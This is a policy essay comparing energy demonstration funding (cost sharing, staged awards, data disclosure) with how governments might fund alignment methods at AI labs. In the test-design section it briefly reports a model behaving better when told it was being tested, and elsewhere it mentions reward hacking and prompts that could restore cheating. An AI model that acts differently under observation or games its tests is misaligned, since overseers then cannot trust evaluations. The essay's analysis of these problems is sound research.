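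If the government pays 50 percent of a project's cost, the funding changes the lab's decision only when the lab's own benefit is between half the cost and the whole cost. If the government pays 80 percent, the range starts at a fifth of the cost. The two minimums in the 2005 act therefore make some economic sense, because a company can usually keep less of the benefit from early research than from a nearly finished product.

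Alignment methods do not fit this pattern. A full-scale trial of gradient routing would be large enough to count as a demonstration, but labs have so little to gain from the method that the trial is economically closer to basic research. A program that copied the 50 percent limit would mostly support methods such as activation probes, which Google has already put into its products at its own expense.

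Even if the government's share is large enough for the lab to go ahead, it is a bad use of public money if the total benefit, including the lab's, is less than the total cost. For the $10 million method that is worth $6 million to the lab, other people must gain at least $4 million.

The formula also shows why companies cared so much about repayment. If a company expects to repay $10 million of a $40 million government contribution, it will treat the offer as worth about $30 million, so the government has to offer more at the start to get the same decision.

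### Finding out what would have happened anyway

Officials cannot observe *b*, and the lab has a reason to understate it. The Clean Coal program had the same difficulty. In 1991 GAO objected that the Energy Department was choosing some projects that companies would probably have built without help. The department answered that it also wanted to speed up adoption, and that supporting promising technologies could do this. GAO accepted this but noted that federal money would attract applications from companies that had planned to pay the full cost themselves. It suggested that the department at least consider whether a project would be built without help when choosing between projects of otherwise similar merit.

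The department's answer is stronger for alignment than it was for coal. If public money brings a method into use a year earlier, the method could be used on several models that would otherwise have gone without it. But almost any applicant can claim that a grant is speeding up its work, and that claim is very hard to check.

Evidence from the reactor program is also indirect. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a research group, told Shenk that without the public money, the private money probably would not have been there either. That is plausible for the early awards, but harder to say of the recent increase for X-energy, because the company had raised $1 billion by going public in April 2026, four months before the announcement. Still, investors may have bought the shares partly because the government was already paying half, in which case that private money also depended partly on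 public money.

A program could ask labs to bid the smallest public share of the cost they would accept. A lab that asks for 50 percent when 20 would do then risks losing the award to a rival. This works best with many bidders, but there are only a handful of frontier labs. Officials could also ask whether the lab has already budgeted for the work or used a similar method before. They should probably be suspicious of any method that makes a product cheaper to run.

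### The cost of delay

Computing and salaries may be the smaller part of *c*. If a trial delays the release of a new model, the lab also loses sales. A lab with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $960 million a week. That is an upper bound on the immediate sales it would lose from a week's delay, and probably a very loose one, because customers go on paying for the older model and some of those who wanted the new one will buy it a week later.

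Losing even a small fraction of a week's revenue would still change the calculation. Suppose a week's delay costs the lab 1 percent of that revenue, or roughly $10 million. The cost of the method in the earlier example then doubles to $20 million, and the smallest share the government could cover and still meet the lab's needs rises from 40 to 70 percent.

A government would also find it difficult to pay for lost sales, because auditors can check a computing bill but the lab's estimate of what it would have sold is close to guesswork. If the government paid all $10 million of the direct costs but nothing for lost sales, the lab would still refuse, because it would lose $10 million in sales for a benefit of $6 million.

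It is better to avoid delaying a release. A lab could run the trial on a copy of a model it has already released while it keeps selling the original. Some checks are quick enough that the delay doesn't matter much, as with Anthropic's 24-hour hold on internal use of Mythos Preview. A method that must be part of the main training run is harder to test without delaying a release, so a lab might reasonably insist on trying it at a smaller scale first.

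### What AI companies have agreed to so far

Companies have begun to share the cost of safety research with governments, but the arrangement differs from the one used in energy. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent researchers that the UK's AI Security Institute created. That is about a fifth of the fund, which exceeds £27 million and includes money from public, philanthropic and other industry sources. OpenAI has no say in which projects receive grants. The institute already had proposals that had passed expert review, and the new money let it support more of them. This is better evidence that the money funded additional work than exists for most energy programs, at least for the research itself.

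The fund supports subjects as varied as game theory and cryptography, and some projects can also get computing and expert help. OpenAI did not commit in its announcement to testing any of the resulting methods on its own models, so the grant does not bring them any closer to its products. In energy terms, OpenAI is helping to pay for the laboratory stage, but nobody has yet offered to share the cost of the first full-scale plant.

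The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab is a larger deal and more closely resembles cost sharing. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists £100 million each from the government and OpenAI, and up to £100 million from Anthropic. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The deal shows that two frontier AI companies will join a public safety project and accept a large nominal share of the cost, although the lab will not do alignment research.

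The companies are contributing in kind. OpenAI is providing computing, credits for using its models and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is providing credits, access and technical support. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, also notes that the government did not say over what period it would spend its own £100 million, or name a director, site or start date.

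Earlier in October 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing worth $50 million a year for five years to British academic labs that study the safety of AI agents, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). That would let academics run much larger experiments on open models, but it would not give them access to a frontier lab's model or training process.

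### What a credit is worth

Energy programs have long accepted contributions in kind. Under the 1992 act (text on OpenJurist), officials calculating the non-federal share had to count staff, services and equipment as well as cash. An auditor can look up an engineer's salary or the price of a turbine. Credits for using an AI model also have a list price, but the company that issues them sets that price and may spend much less to supply the service.

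In the biosecurity lab, the companies appear to provide two-thirds of the £300 million. If the credits and support cost them only half of the stated value, they really contribute £100 million and the government pays half of the real total. If the cost is a fifth of the stated value, they contribute £40 million and the government's share rises to about 71 percent. The true proportion is not public, and the Cabinet Office did not explain how the companies arrived at their figures. The contribution of "up to" £100 million could also turn out to be much smaller if the lab never uses all its credits.

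The list price of the credits is sometimes the right measure of what the company gives up. The company loses a sale at full price if the biosecurity lab would otherwise have paid cash for the same service, or if computing is so scarce that the company could have sold every hour it gives away. Otherwise, the cost of supplying the credits is a better estimate. If the researchers would have preferred staff or laboratory equipment, the credits may be worth less to them than the company spent.

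To ensure that the government and the company each contribute a full half, a program could count only the credits that researchers use, valued at the lowest price any large customer pays. It could also ask for part of the company's contribution in cash. Access has no market price. For an alignment trial, a lab's most valuable contribution may be permission to alter a training run, along with an engineer who knows how the run works. It would be better to write these terms into the agreement, naming the model and the length of access, than to invent a value in pounds and add it to the total.

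### A tax credit instead of grants

Under the *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, companies could claim a 25 percent tax credit for research into AI security and responsible development, including alignment. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings with exceptions for security, and maintain a public policy on how it manages risk. The credit would expire after ten years. ARI argues that commercial pressure leads companies to neglect this work. It cites OpenAI, which promised in 2023 to give 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on the control of very capable AI, then disbanded the team less than a year later.

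Unlike a demonstration program, a tax credit doesn't require an official to choose the projects, which removes much of the opportunity for political favouritism. But a 25 percent share is low. Under the adoption formula, it changes the decision only for work that would already return at least three-quarters of its cost to the lab, so it would do little for a method that brings the lab almost nothing.

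The requirement to exceed last year's spending is meant to ensure that the credit funds work labs would not otherwise have done. Its effect depends on whether the credit covers only the increase or all of this year's spending, which ARI does not specify. Suppose a lab spent $100 million last year and spends $120 million this year. If the credit covers only the increase, the lab receives $5 million. If it covers all spending, the lab receives $30 million for the same $20 million of extra work, so the public pays more than the increase itself.

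Even the stricter version would be easy to satisfy in a fast-growing industry. A lab that doubles its budget could raise its safety spending by 20 percent, collect the credit and still spend a smaller share of its budget on safety than before. The qualifying work also includes data privacy and protection against unauthorised access, which companies already have strong commercial reasons to pay for. A credit that covered only alignment, measured as a share of the lab's research spending, would be harder to claim through ordinary growth, though companies would then argue about what counts as alignment.

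### Whether rich labs should get public money at all

A lab with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $7.5 million about every 80 minutes, so it seems odd for taxpayers to help it pay for anything. Economists would reply, correctly, that even a rich company will turn down a project that costs $10 million and returns $6 million, but this does not show that the government should make up the difference. If the public needs a method and the lab can easily afford it, the government could require the lab to use it.

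Requiring labs to use a safety method costs taxpayers less than subsidizing it, and is fairer if the danger comes from the lab's own product. But regulators need to know that the method works before they require it. They should not make every lab use gradient routing on present evidence, since it ruined the coding ability of one test model. A publicly funded demonstration could supply the missing evidence, which rival labs could also use. The Clean Coal program is a precedent. Congress directed two of its five rounds at pollution from existing coal plants, whose owners were causing acid rain. The government helped pay for the first examples of the equipment but did not commit to cleaning up every power station in the country.

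Another objection is that money is interchangeable. A lab that receives $5 million for an alignment trial it had already planned can spend its own $5 million on making models more capable. Careful selection reduces this risk but can't remove it while the lab knows more about its plans than the government does.

Much of the difficulty would go away if the government paid an outside team, rather than the lab, to adapt and test the method. The lab could contribute computing, staff time and access to a model. This is roughly how the biosecurity lab divides the work. The government could then cover most of the cash cost of an unprofitable method without enriching a company that doesn't need the help. But the outside team would depend on the lab's cooperation, so the agreement would have to prevent the lab from withdrawing access if early results look embarrassing.

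The lab would still need a reason to take part. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently saw some benefit in offering up to £200 million of services for biosecurity, perhaps to their reputation or their relations with the British government. But an alignment demonstration would require the lab to change how it trains its models, which the biosecurity offer did not, and goodwill may not be enough to make up for the cost.

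## Releasing money in stages and stopping weak projects

Cost sharing limits the government's share of a project's cost, but officials also need a way to stop funding a project that is going badly. Energy programs usually release an award one stage at a time. The Energy Department's carbon capture projects after 2009 suggest that this can save a lot of money, provided senior officials don't override the spending limits. Stages would be quicker and cheaper in alignment than in energy, but the tests between them would be much less reliable, and a test that is unreliable enough costs more money than it saves.

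### The phases of an award

The department normally runs a large award in phases, according to GAO's *Carbon Capture and Storage* (2021). In the definition phase, the company decides what it will build and does the preliminary engineering. It completes the engineering in the design phase, then builds the plant and operates it for a trial period, which lasted three years at Petra Nova, the capture plant in Texas.

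The department and the company agree on milestones for each phase, and the department sets a target for its own spending. At the end of a phase, the company submits a continuation application describing its progress and its plan for the next phase. Officials review the technical results and the company's compliance with the agreement, and check that Congress has provided the money. If the company has missed its milestones, the department can end the agreement.

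Many of the milestones are commercial. Before construction, a company may need a contract to sell its electricity, somewhere to store the carbon dioxide, a firm price from a builder and commitments from lenders. These are good tests because they are cheap and hard to fake. The department expected to spend $15 million on the definition phase of a power station that the developer Summit planned in Texas. If the department had stopped funding the project when Summit could not find investors, it would have lost about that much.

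Down-selection adds competition to staged funding. The department funds a small first phase for many projects, then funds only the best in full.

### Coal plants and industrial plants

The department used down-selection for carbon capture projects at industrial sites such as refineries and chemical plants, paying 13 projects to do further design work and then choosing three. It did not do this for eight coal projects, which it committed itself to as soon as it selected them, although most had not yet done detailed engineering.

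| | Coal projects | Industrial projects |
|---|---|---|
| Projects at the start | 8 | 13 |
| Projects chosen for full funding | 8 | 3 |
| Plants built | 1 | 2 |
| Federal money for the projects chosen for full funding | $684 million | $438 million |
| Part of that money that produced no plant | $489 million | $13 million |
| Average planned budget, public and private | Over $1.4 billion | About $360 million |

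The coal plant was Petra Nova, which stopped operating in 2020. The industrial plants, at a hydrogen facility in Texas and an ethanol plant in Illinois, were still running in October 2021. The third industrial project was to capture carbon dioxide from a new methanol plant in Louisiana, and ended when the developers cancelled the plant.

Of the 13 industrial projects that entered the competition, two became working plants, or 15 percent. That is close to the coal program's rate of one in eight, or 12.5 percent. The industrial rate rises to two in three only if the ten projects dropped in the competition are left out. The programs differed more in how much they spent on failures. About 71 percent of the coal money produced no plant, compared with 3 percent of the industrial money. The 3 percent is somewhat too low because it excludes what the department paid the ten dropped projects.

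Other differences between the coal and industrial projects confound this comparison. The coal projects were about four times as expensive on average, and their electricity had to compete with increasingly cheap natural gas. Industrial companies could more easily pay for their smaller projects themselves. Officials and companies told GAO that the technical problems could be solved and that economic problems ended most of the projects. A design competition would probably have saved the department money on coal, but it might not have produced a second coal plant.

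The department was also in a hurry because much of the money came from the Recovery Act, the 2009 economic stimulus law, and would expire in September 2015. Officials cut the coal negotiations from as much as a year to less than three months and signed agreements with some terms still conditional. They later said they had limited power to enforce such terms. Southern Company withdrew a project in Alabama because it had too little time to plan for an investment of nearly $700 million. But the industrial projects also used Recovery Act money, so the deadline did not rule out a design competition.

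### How officials got around the limits

The department ended its agreements with four of the coal projects before construction. It had planned to spend $176 million on them up to that point and actually spent $472 million. The Summit project received $118 million for its definition phase, almost eight times the original target.

Officials did this partly by reducing what the companies had to pay. Summit's share of the cost of some early work fell from 50 percent to 40 percent in 2012 and to 20 percent in 2014. At FutureGen 2.0, a plan to convert an Illinois power station and store its carbon dioxide, the company's share of the cost of designing the power station fell from 20 percent to 1 percent, so it had almost no financial reason to give up.

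The department also moved money from later phases into earlier ones. It did so 12 times for Summit, shifting about $73 million set aside for construction and operation. And it let the projects draw their Recovery Act money faster than the original agreements allowed.

Senior officials made these decisions. The Secretary of Energy ordered the lower cost shares for FutureGen, although the department's fossil energy office had warned that the schedule was very optimistic and that large cost increases were likely. Senior officials argued that a bigger federal stake would reassure lenders, and that companies had applied expecting a climate law that Congress never passed. They also wanted to support employment. As a result, a company that missed its financing milestone received more money, even though the milestone was meant to limit its funding.

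The expiry date probably made this worse. If the department saved $50 million by stopping a project in 2014, it had little time to spend the money on a better one. Officials would have had more reason to stop weak projects if the department could have kept the savings.

The department stopped the spending only after outside pressure. It ended the FutureGen agreements in January 2015, after Congress declined to extend the deadline. By then the two parts of the project had received about $200 million, more than the $130 million that ITIF reports. The department had known since 2012 that Summit was struggling to find private investors, but it did not end that agreement until August 2016, four months after its inspector general recommended suspending the money. In 2021 the government was suing Summit's backers for $13.8 million they had promised to repay if the first phase was not finished.

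GAO recommended down-selection and more time for negotiations. It also asked Congress to consider requiring regular reports on each project's spending and progress, because better internal rules might not restrain the department's leaders.

### Building in smaller steps

None of the five carbon capture projects with budgets above $500 million was completed. Larger samples also suggest that size is a problem. Nemet and colleagues recorded the timing, purpose and scale of 511 demonstration projects in nine areas, including nuclear power, wind, steel and synthetic fuels. They recommend many demonstrations in sequence, each larger than the last, so that every team can learn from the one before. They base this on case histories and earlier research as well as the data, so it is not a statistical finding that programs built this way succeed more often.

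The data also show that governments have followed textbook advice on cost sharing only loosely. The public share varied widely even among projects using the same technology. In Nemet's slides on the data, the private share falls slightly over time when it should rise, but the trend is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Wang, Akimoto and Nemet (2021) tested the effect of size more directly, on 263 carbon capture projects from 1995 to 2018. They used a hazard model, which estimates how a project's characteristics change its risk of ending at any given time. Each additional million tonnes of annual capture capacity raised the risk that a project would stop or go on hold by nearly 50 percent. For example, if a project had a 10 percent risk in a given year, one designed to capture a million tonnes more a year would have a risk of nearly 15 percent. Existing government support was not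 enough to offset the added risk.

A project's size can cause financial problems as well as engineering ones. The American Ceramic Society's *Obstacles and opportunities to commercializing carbon capture and storage* summarises an analysis in which projects with higher capital costs were more likely to fail. In the European Union's NER 300 program, wind and solar projects succeeded, but the carbon capture projects never reached a final investment decision. *Demonstrating climate mitigation technologies* (2018) attributes this partly to program rules that disadvantaged large projects and partly to weak market incentives.

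Engineers have their own rule of thumb for scaling up. Modern Power Systems' *What lessons can we learn from past projects* recommends at most doubling a plant's size at each step and running it for two years before the next. British steam power stations grew in roughly this way in the later twentieth century. The developers of the Kemper County plant in Mississippi tested their coal gasifier at 50 tonnes a day and then enlarged it more than a hundredfold. The owner gave up on gasifying coal there in 2017.

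However, the rule makes scaling up slow. A hundredfold increase takes seven doublings, or about 14 years of operation plus the time to build each plant. The Dresden reactor worked even though it was forty times the size of its predecessors.

Small steps are much more practical for alignment, because a team with enough computing power can repeat an experiment on a larger model in weeks. It could move from a small open model to a large one, then to an older commercial model, and finally to a lab's newest model. But size is an imperfect guide to difficulty. A model that has learned to recognise tests may pose a problem that no smaller model did, even if the team scaled up gradually.

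### When a test is worth paying for

Suppose ten companies each propose a $100 million project. Three of the projects will work if finished, but nobody knows which three. If the government pays for all ten, it spends $1 billion on three successes, or about $333 million each.

Now suppose that the first $10 million of each budget pays for a design phase that ends in a test. The test passes 80 percent of sound projects and 30 percent of unsound ones. On average, 2.4 sound and 2.1 unsound projects continue. The government spends $100 million on the design phase and another $90 million on each of the 4.5 projects that continue, for a total of $505 million, or about $210 million per success.

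If the test passes 80 percent of both kinds, eight projects continue and the total is $820 million. There are still 2.4 successes, so each costs about $342 million. This is worse than having no test, because the test chooses no better than drawing lots and the government has wasted $20 million on the first phases of the two projects it rejects.

More generally, let *q* be the fraction of projects that are sound, *a* the fraction of sound projects that pass and *b* the fraction of unsound ones that pass. If the first phase costs *f* and the whole project costs *K*, the cost per success is

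[*f* + (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*) × (*K* − *f*)] / *qa*.

The following table applies this to the ten projects.

| Sound projects that pass | Unsound projects that pass | Total spending | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | No test | $1,000 million | 3 | $333 million |
| 80 percent | 30 percent | $505 million | 2.4 | $210 million |
| 80 percent | 60 percent | $694 million | 2.4 | $289 million |
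| 80 percent | 80 percent | $820 million | 2.4 | $342 million |
| 80 percent | 90 percent | $883 million | 2.4 | $368 million |

With these costs, a test that passes 80 percent of sound projects lowers the cost per success only if it passes fewer than about 77 percent of unsound ones. Even a mediocre test is therefore useful when the first phase is cheap and most proposals are unsound.

The test also rejects some projects that would have worked, so cost per success is not the only thing that matters. In the $210 million case, the government saves $495 million and loses 0.6 of a success on average. If a working project is worth more than $825 million to the public, the government would do better to fund all ten. It can avoid this choice if it receives more good proposals than it can afford to fund. If it applied the same test to twenty similar applicants, it would get 4.8 successes on average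 for about $1 billion.

A second test helps less than the first. Suppose the surviving projects each spend another $20 million and then undergo a second test, which has the same pass rates but makes mistakes unrelated to those of the first. The cost per success falls only from $210 million to $192 million, and the number of successes falls to 1.9. If the second test makes the same mistakes as the first, it adds no information.

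### Tests of alignment methods

A reactor runs the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but Fable 5.2 behaved better when it was told it was being tested. If some methods mainly teach models to recognize tests, unsound methods might pass a decision point more often than sound ones, as in the last row of the table.

The people who propose a method can also game the test without being dishonest. If they know which benchmark will decide their funding, they will keep adjusting the method until its score improves. It would be safer to finalize the method first and then have a separate team write the tests. That team could draw on labs' records of real failures.

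Nobody knows the pass rates *a* and *b* for current alignment tests, but a program could estimate them before relying on a test. Researchers could deliberately train faults into a set of models, treat some with a remedy known to work and others with one known not to, and count how many in each group pass. The estimate would probably be too optimistic, because an artificial fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident in training, but it would still help rule out the worst tests.

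Mistakes at a decision point also have different consequences in alignment than in energy. A government that funds an unsound power plant loses money, and everyone can see that the plant does not work, but a lab that adopts an unsound alignment method may relax other precautions because it believes the method works. But a method that prevents a very harmful failure could be worth far more than $825 million, which is a reason not to reject methods on thin evidence. A program could use its tests to decide how much more to spend on a method, and rely on stricter checks to decide whether a lab should depend on it.

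Some milestones do not require measuring alignment. A program could refuse to pay for a full-scale trial until a lab has agreed in writing to provide a particular model and an engineer. It could also require an outside team to reproduce the original result. Meeting these milestones would not prove that the method works, but a team that cannot meet them is unlikely to get further, much like a power company without a lender.

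### How Britain's Safeguarded AI program changed

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, planned an AI safety program similar to a staged energy program. The £59 million program, Safeguarded AI, aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check other AI systems' actions against a mathematical model of the world and give guarantees about their safety. ARIA wanted to demonstrate the gatekeeper in areas such as power grids and supply chains, so the program was not designed to test a frontier lab's training methods.

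ARIA planned to use down-selection twice. *Safeguarded AI* (2024), its call for applications of the technology, offered £5.4 million to about ten teams for pilot projects lasting 12 to 15 months. ARIA expected to follow this with a little over £8 million for two to four full-time teams. It would judge the pilots on criteria such as access to data, knowledge of customers' needs and a credible route to use.

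For the machine learning work, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) offered a total of £1 million to up to five teams to spend three and a half months planning a new non-profit organisation. One applicant would then receive £18 million, though ARIA said it "may choose to fund zero teams". The second-phase call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), also required applicants to find at least £3.6 million from other sources. ARIA was therefore risking only about 5 percent of its own £19 million before its main decision.

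ARIA never made the £18 million award. The program's director, David Dalrymple, explained in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving faster than he had expected. He thought many of the abilities the new organisation was meant to develop would probably soon exist anyway, and that ARIA would most likely select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, the chief executive agreed, and ARIA abandoned the selection shortly before applications closed. The money went instead to software tools for mathematical proof, according to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised plan of May 2026.

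ARIA stopped because it doubted that the work still needed public money. Energy officials find this question, known as additionality, very hard to answer. Because the field moves so fast, reviewers at each decision point should probably check whether a lab has already solved the problem, as well as whether the project has met its targets. ARIA's forecast was reasonable, given the evidence cited in its later cybersecurity call. In a benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues (2025), standard language models wrote programs with machine-checked proofs for 82 percent of tasks in one programming language, but only 27 percent in another.

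Senior people departed from the plan at both ARIA and the Energy Department, but at ARIA they did so to stop spending. That was probably easier because ARIA could move the £18 million to another part of the same program, whereas the Energy Department's stimulus money was about to expire.

Stopping the £18 million competition hurt applicants, who had spent months preparing for it. It asked for proposals of 30 to 50 pages. According to *Safeguarded AI*, the program's web page, ARIA also dropped the planned second phase for applications such as supply chains and turned to cybersecurity. It let the existing pilots finish and considered extending a few. One pilot team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. If funders often cancel the second phase, good teams may stop entering the first, so a program might reasonably pay applicants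 for preparing a full proposal.

The new cybersecurity work has much shorter stages. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) offered £20 million for three to six teams to build software with mathematically proved security properties. Each team works in eight-week cycles. It spends six weeks building and proving a component, then an independent "red team" spends a week trying to break it. In the last week, the team studies the results and agrees on a new target with ARIA. The red team is necessary because a proof shows only that the software meets its written specification, which may not cover every possible attack.

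Each cycle ends with a new target, so the cycles are mainly a way to adjust the work, although ARIA may give extra money to a team that is ready to move towards real use. By December 2026, ARIA was taking new applications in quarterly batches, and its *Safeguarded AI* warned that ARIA might make no awards in a given round.

Eight-week phases suit AI research much better than the multi-year phases of a power plant project. Alignment researchers could also easily copy the independent attack, but they would find the proofs harder to imitate because nobody has written a complete specification of what it means for a general-purpose model to pursue the goals people intend.

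### A large grant with few conditions

Resolution, a nonprofit that works on alignment, received a much larger award with fewer stages. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the philanthropic funder committed $108 million without conditions and another $52 million that depends on how well Resolution's hiring goes and how much computing it needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports that Resolution had launched in June 2026, the month before the announcement, and that Coefficient's chief executive called the grant the funder's largest yet for technical AI safety.

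About a third of the money depends on Resolution's ability to use it. Unlike the Energy Department's usual terms for funding a power plant, these apparently allow Resolution to receive the full amount even if its research disappoints, as long as it hires good people and needs the computing.

Checks on hiring are easier to defend for this kind of research. Resolution plans to use AI systems to speed up theoretical alignment work, alongside experiments, and would count learning why alignment is hard as a useful result. No simple test could show after a year whether such a program was sound, and a test as poor as the one in the $342 million example would only add cost. Checking whether the group can hire is less ambitious, but it addresses a real risk for an organisation that is a few weeks old.

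Still, $108 million is a lot to commit before seeing any results. Coefficient could have released the same sum in yearly instalments after an outside review, with a strong presumption that payments would continue. That might have made hiring harder, since researchers are less likely to leave a well-paid job for an organisation with one year of secure funding. Staged funding saves the funder money partly by shifting risk onto the people doing the work, and alignment researchers who could earn more at a frontier lab don't have to accept that risk.

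The grant also does not fund demonstrations. Resolution says it will pay for small and medium-sized experiments but "no large training runs". In Britain, AISI reports that the Alignment Project has made its first 60 awards, which could serve as the broad first phase of a down-selection. Neither funder has yet announced a second phase to test the most promising methods in a frontier lab's own training process.

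## Publishing results while protecting company secrets

When a government and a company split the cost of a demonstration evenly, the government wants other companies to learn from it, while the company wants an advantage over them. The Clean Coal program let companies keep their inventions and, for a few years, withhold sensitive data, and the Energy Department wrote its own assessment of each finished project. A similar arrangement could work for alignment if the delays were much shorter. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside their offices, on terms that would let outsiders check an alignment method without giving a rival lab enough information to copy it.

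### The price of openness

In the earlier example, a $100 million plant had an even chance of producing $500 million of benefits. The company kept 30 percent of the benefit, so it needed a little over $25 million of public money. If the government makes the company publish everything it learns, rivals will copy some of the work. If that cuts the company's share to 20 percent, it expects only $50 million, and the subsidy has to double.

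Whether that is a good deal depends on what the rivals do with the information. If they only take customers from the first company, the total benefit stays the same and taxpayers have spent an extra $25 million. If they build more plants and the total rises to $600 million, the first company expects $60 million and needs a subsidy of $40 million. The government pays $15 million more than under secrecy, but the expected benefit to everyone rises by $50 million.

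### The Clean Coal rules on data and inventions

Some companies hesitated to give the Energy Department technical data because they feared the department would make it public. In its 1994 review of the program, GAO listed this among the causes of delay in the early negotiations. The department needed the data to judge a project's progress. It asked each company to mark the parts it considered proprietary, and let the company negotiate which of the plant's results would stay confidential. Before the fourth round, Congress also allowed the department to protect certain sensitive data for up to five years after a project ended.

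Companies kept the rights to their inventions but had to promise to sell or license the technology if the demonstration succeeded. If they then did neither, the department could let someone else commercialize it. This guarded against companies taking public money to develop a technology and then shelving it to protect an older product. The department also kept a limited right to use the technology for the government's own purposes.

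After a company issued its final report, the department wrote a separate assessment for potential buyers. It covered how well the project had collected the data buyers need, and the technology's probable cost and environmental benefits in commercial use. GAO thought such a check would help ensure that companies reported accurately. Those it interviewed were generally satisfied with how the department shared results, and many praised its annual conference. But most belonged to the program, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that a utility outside it could get the details it needed.

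A five-year delay in publishing would be far too long for alignment research, since Anthropic needed at most four months to put inoculation prompting into a commercial model. A delay of a few months would still give the first lab a head start.

The government's right to let others use a shelved technology would also need to change. Much of what makes an alignment method work is practical knowledge that no patent describes. If a lab abandoned a method, permission to use it would help a rival little unless the lab had already been required to write down how it trained the model.

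### Does publishing results help a technology spread?

ITIF's *U.S. May Need New Agency to Bridge Gap* summarizes Hart's review of 53 clean-energy projects. Hart wanted officials to take information sharing more seriously and recommended making it one of the criteria for evaluating a project. Hart accepted that this could make private partners less willing to invest, but expected it to speed up adoption and increase competition.

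*Analysis of Federally Funded Demonstration Projects* (Baer, Johnson and Merrow, 1976), a RAND study of 24 projects, concluded that "information dissemination is not a serious problem". It found that adoption depended on market demand.

The two studies may be describing different kinds of information. News that a plant works spreads easily through conferences and the trade press. A record of which parts corroded and what the repairs cost is harder to obtain, and the operator has a reason to keep it private. Hart found that operating experience was one of the main benefits attracting private partners. In RAND's successful projects, the intended users tended to take part in planning and operations, so many likely buyers would have known the details before anyone published a report.

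Demand may explain the rest, since a better report will not help a technology that nobody wants. Gradient routing fits RAND's account, because no frontier lab has reported using it since it was published. Probes fit Hart's account better, because Google wanted them and its engineers could compare their designs with one that Anthropic had published. A program that only publishes results will probably help most with methods that labs already want.

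### What a second lab would need

The resources OpenAI offers its outside evaluators are close to what another lab would need to reproduce a method. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's list, which includes source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation, checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training), and discussions with the engineers who did the work. The discussions would be the hardest to publish, since engineers rarely write down everything they know.

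The risks and safer forms in this table are judgements based on the methods described earlier.

| Information | Why a second lab needs it | What it could give away | A safer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training details | Small changes can ruin a method | How the lab trains its best models | Settings for the method itself, with a full example on an open model |
| Training data | To repeat the procedure | Harmful material or valuable commercial data | A sample, plus the instructions for producing more |
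| Failed attempts | To avoid repeating them | Weaknesses that remain in models now in use | Publication after the lab has fixed or retired the model |
| Costs | To decide whether the method is worth adopting | The size of the lab's training runs | The percentage increase in computing |
| Tests | To check that the method worked | Answers that later models could learn in training | Some public tests, and others that an evaluator keeps private |

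A lab can disclose the cost figures, for example, in a less sensitive form. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names computing and training information as commercially sensitive. But if a second lab knows that the method added 12 percent to the computing for a training run, it can work out its own cost without knowing how many chip-hours its rival used.

Security-sensitive details are harder to separate from the method. The exact wording of an inoculation prompt would help a second lab reproduce the result, because small changes can remove much of the benefit. It would also help an attacker, who could type the prompt to bring the cheating back. The first lab could publish how it chose its prompts and demonstrate the method on an open model, while keeping its production prompts secret.

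Labs have little reason to publish failed attempts voluntarily, so a funder should make publishing them a condition of the award. Suppose a lab tries 20 versions of a method at $500,000 each and none works. If it doesn't publish those results, three rivals with the same idea could spend another $30 million finding out the same thing.

Commercial secrecy should be less of a problem for the methods that most need public money. A lab that earns almost nothing from an alignment method loses little when a rival copies it. A lab would have more reason to guard the details of methods that reduce reward hacking, because these methods can also make a model better at customers' programming tasks. Even when a method is unprofitable, the lab will want to protect the production model it used in the trial.

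### How Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators in

In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR "employee-like access" to its systems. METR has six people there, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive information, EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

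METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) soon showed how broad that exception could be. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

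METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the missing evidence. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A government that funded a demonstration would be in the same position unless it secured access before paying. The Energy Department could see data that it had promised not to publish, and an alignment program should insist on at least the same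 access.

How much a lab redacts will depend on the subject. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it found only five redactions, and judged that the public would not have learned much more about the risks if they had been restored. The speed of a lab's research is more sensitive because competitors can learn from the evidence how to catch up. An alignment demonstration would probably be between these two in sensitivity. The public could learn whether the method worked without seeing much confidential material, but another lab would want the training details that Anthropic is most likely to withhold.

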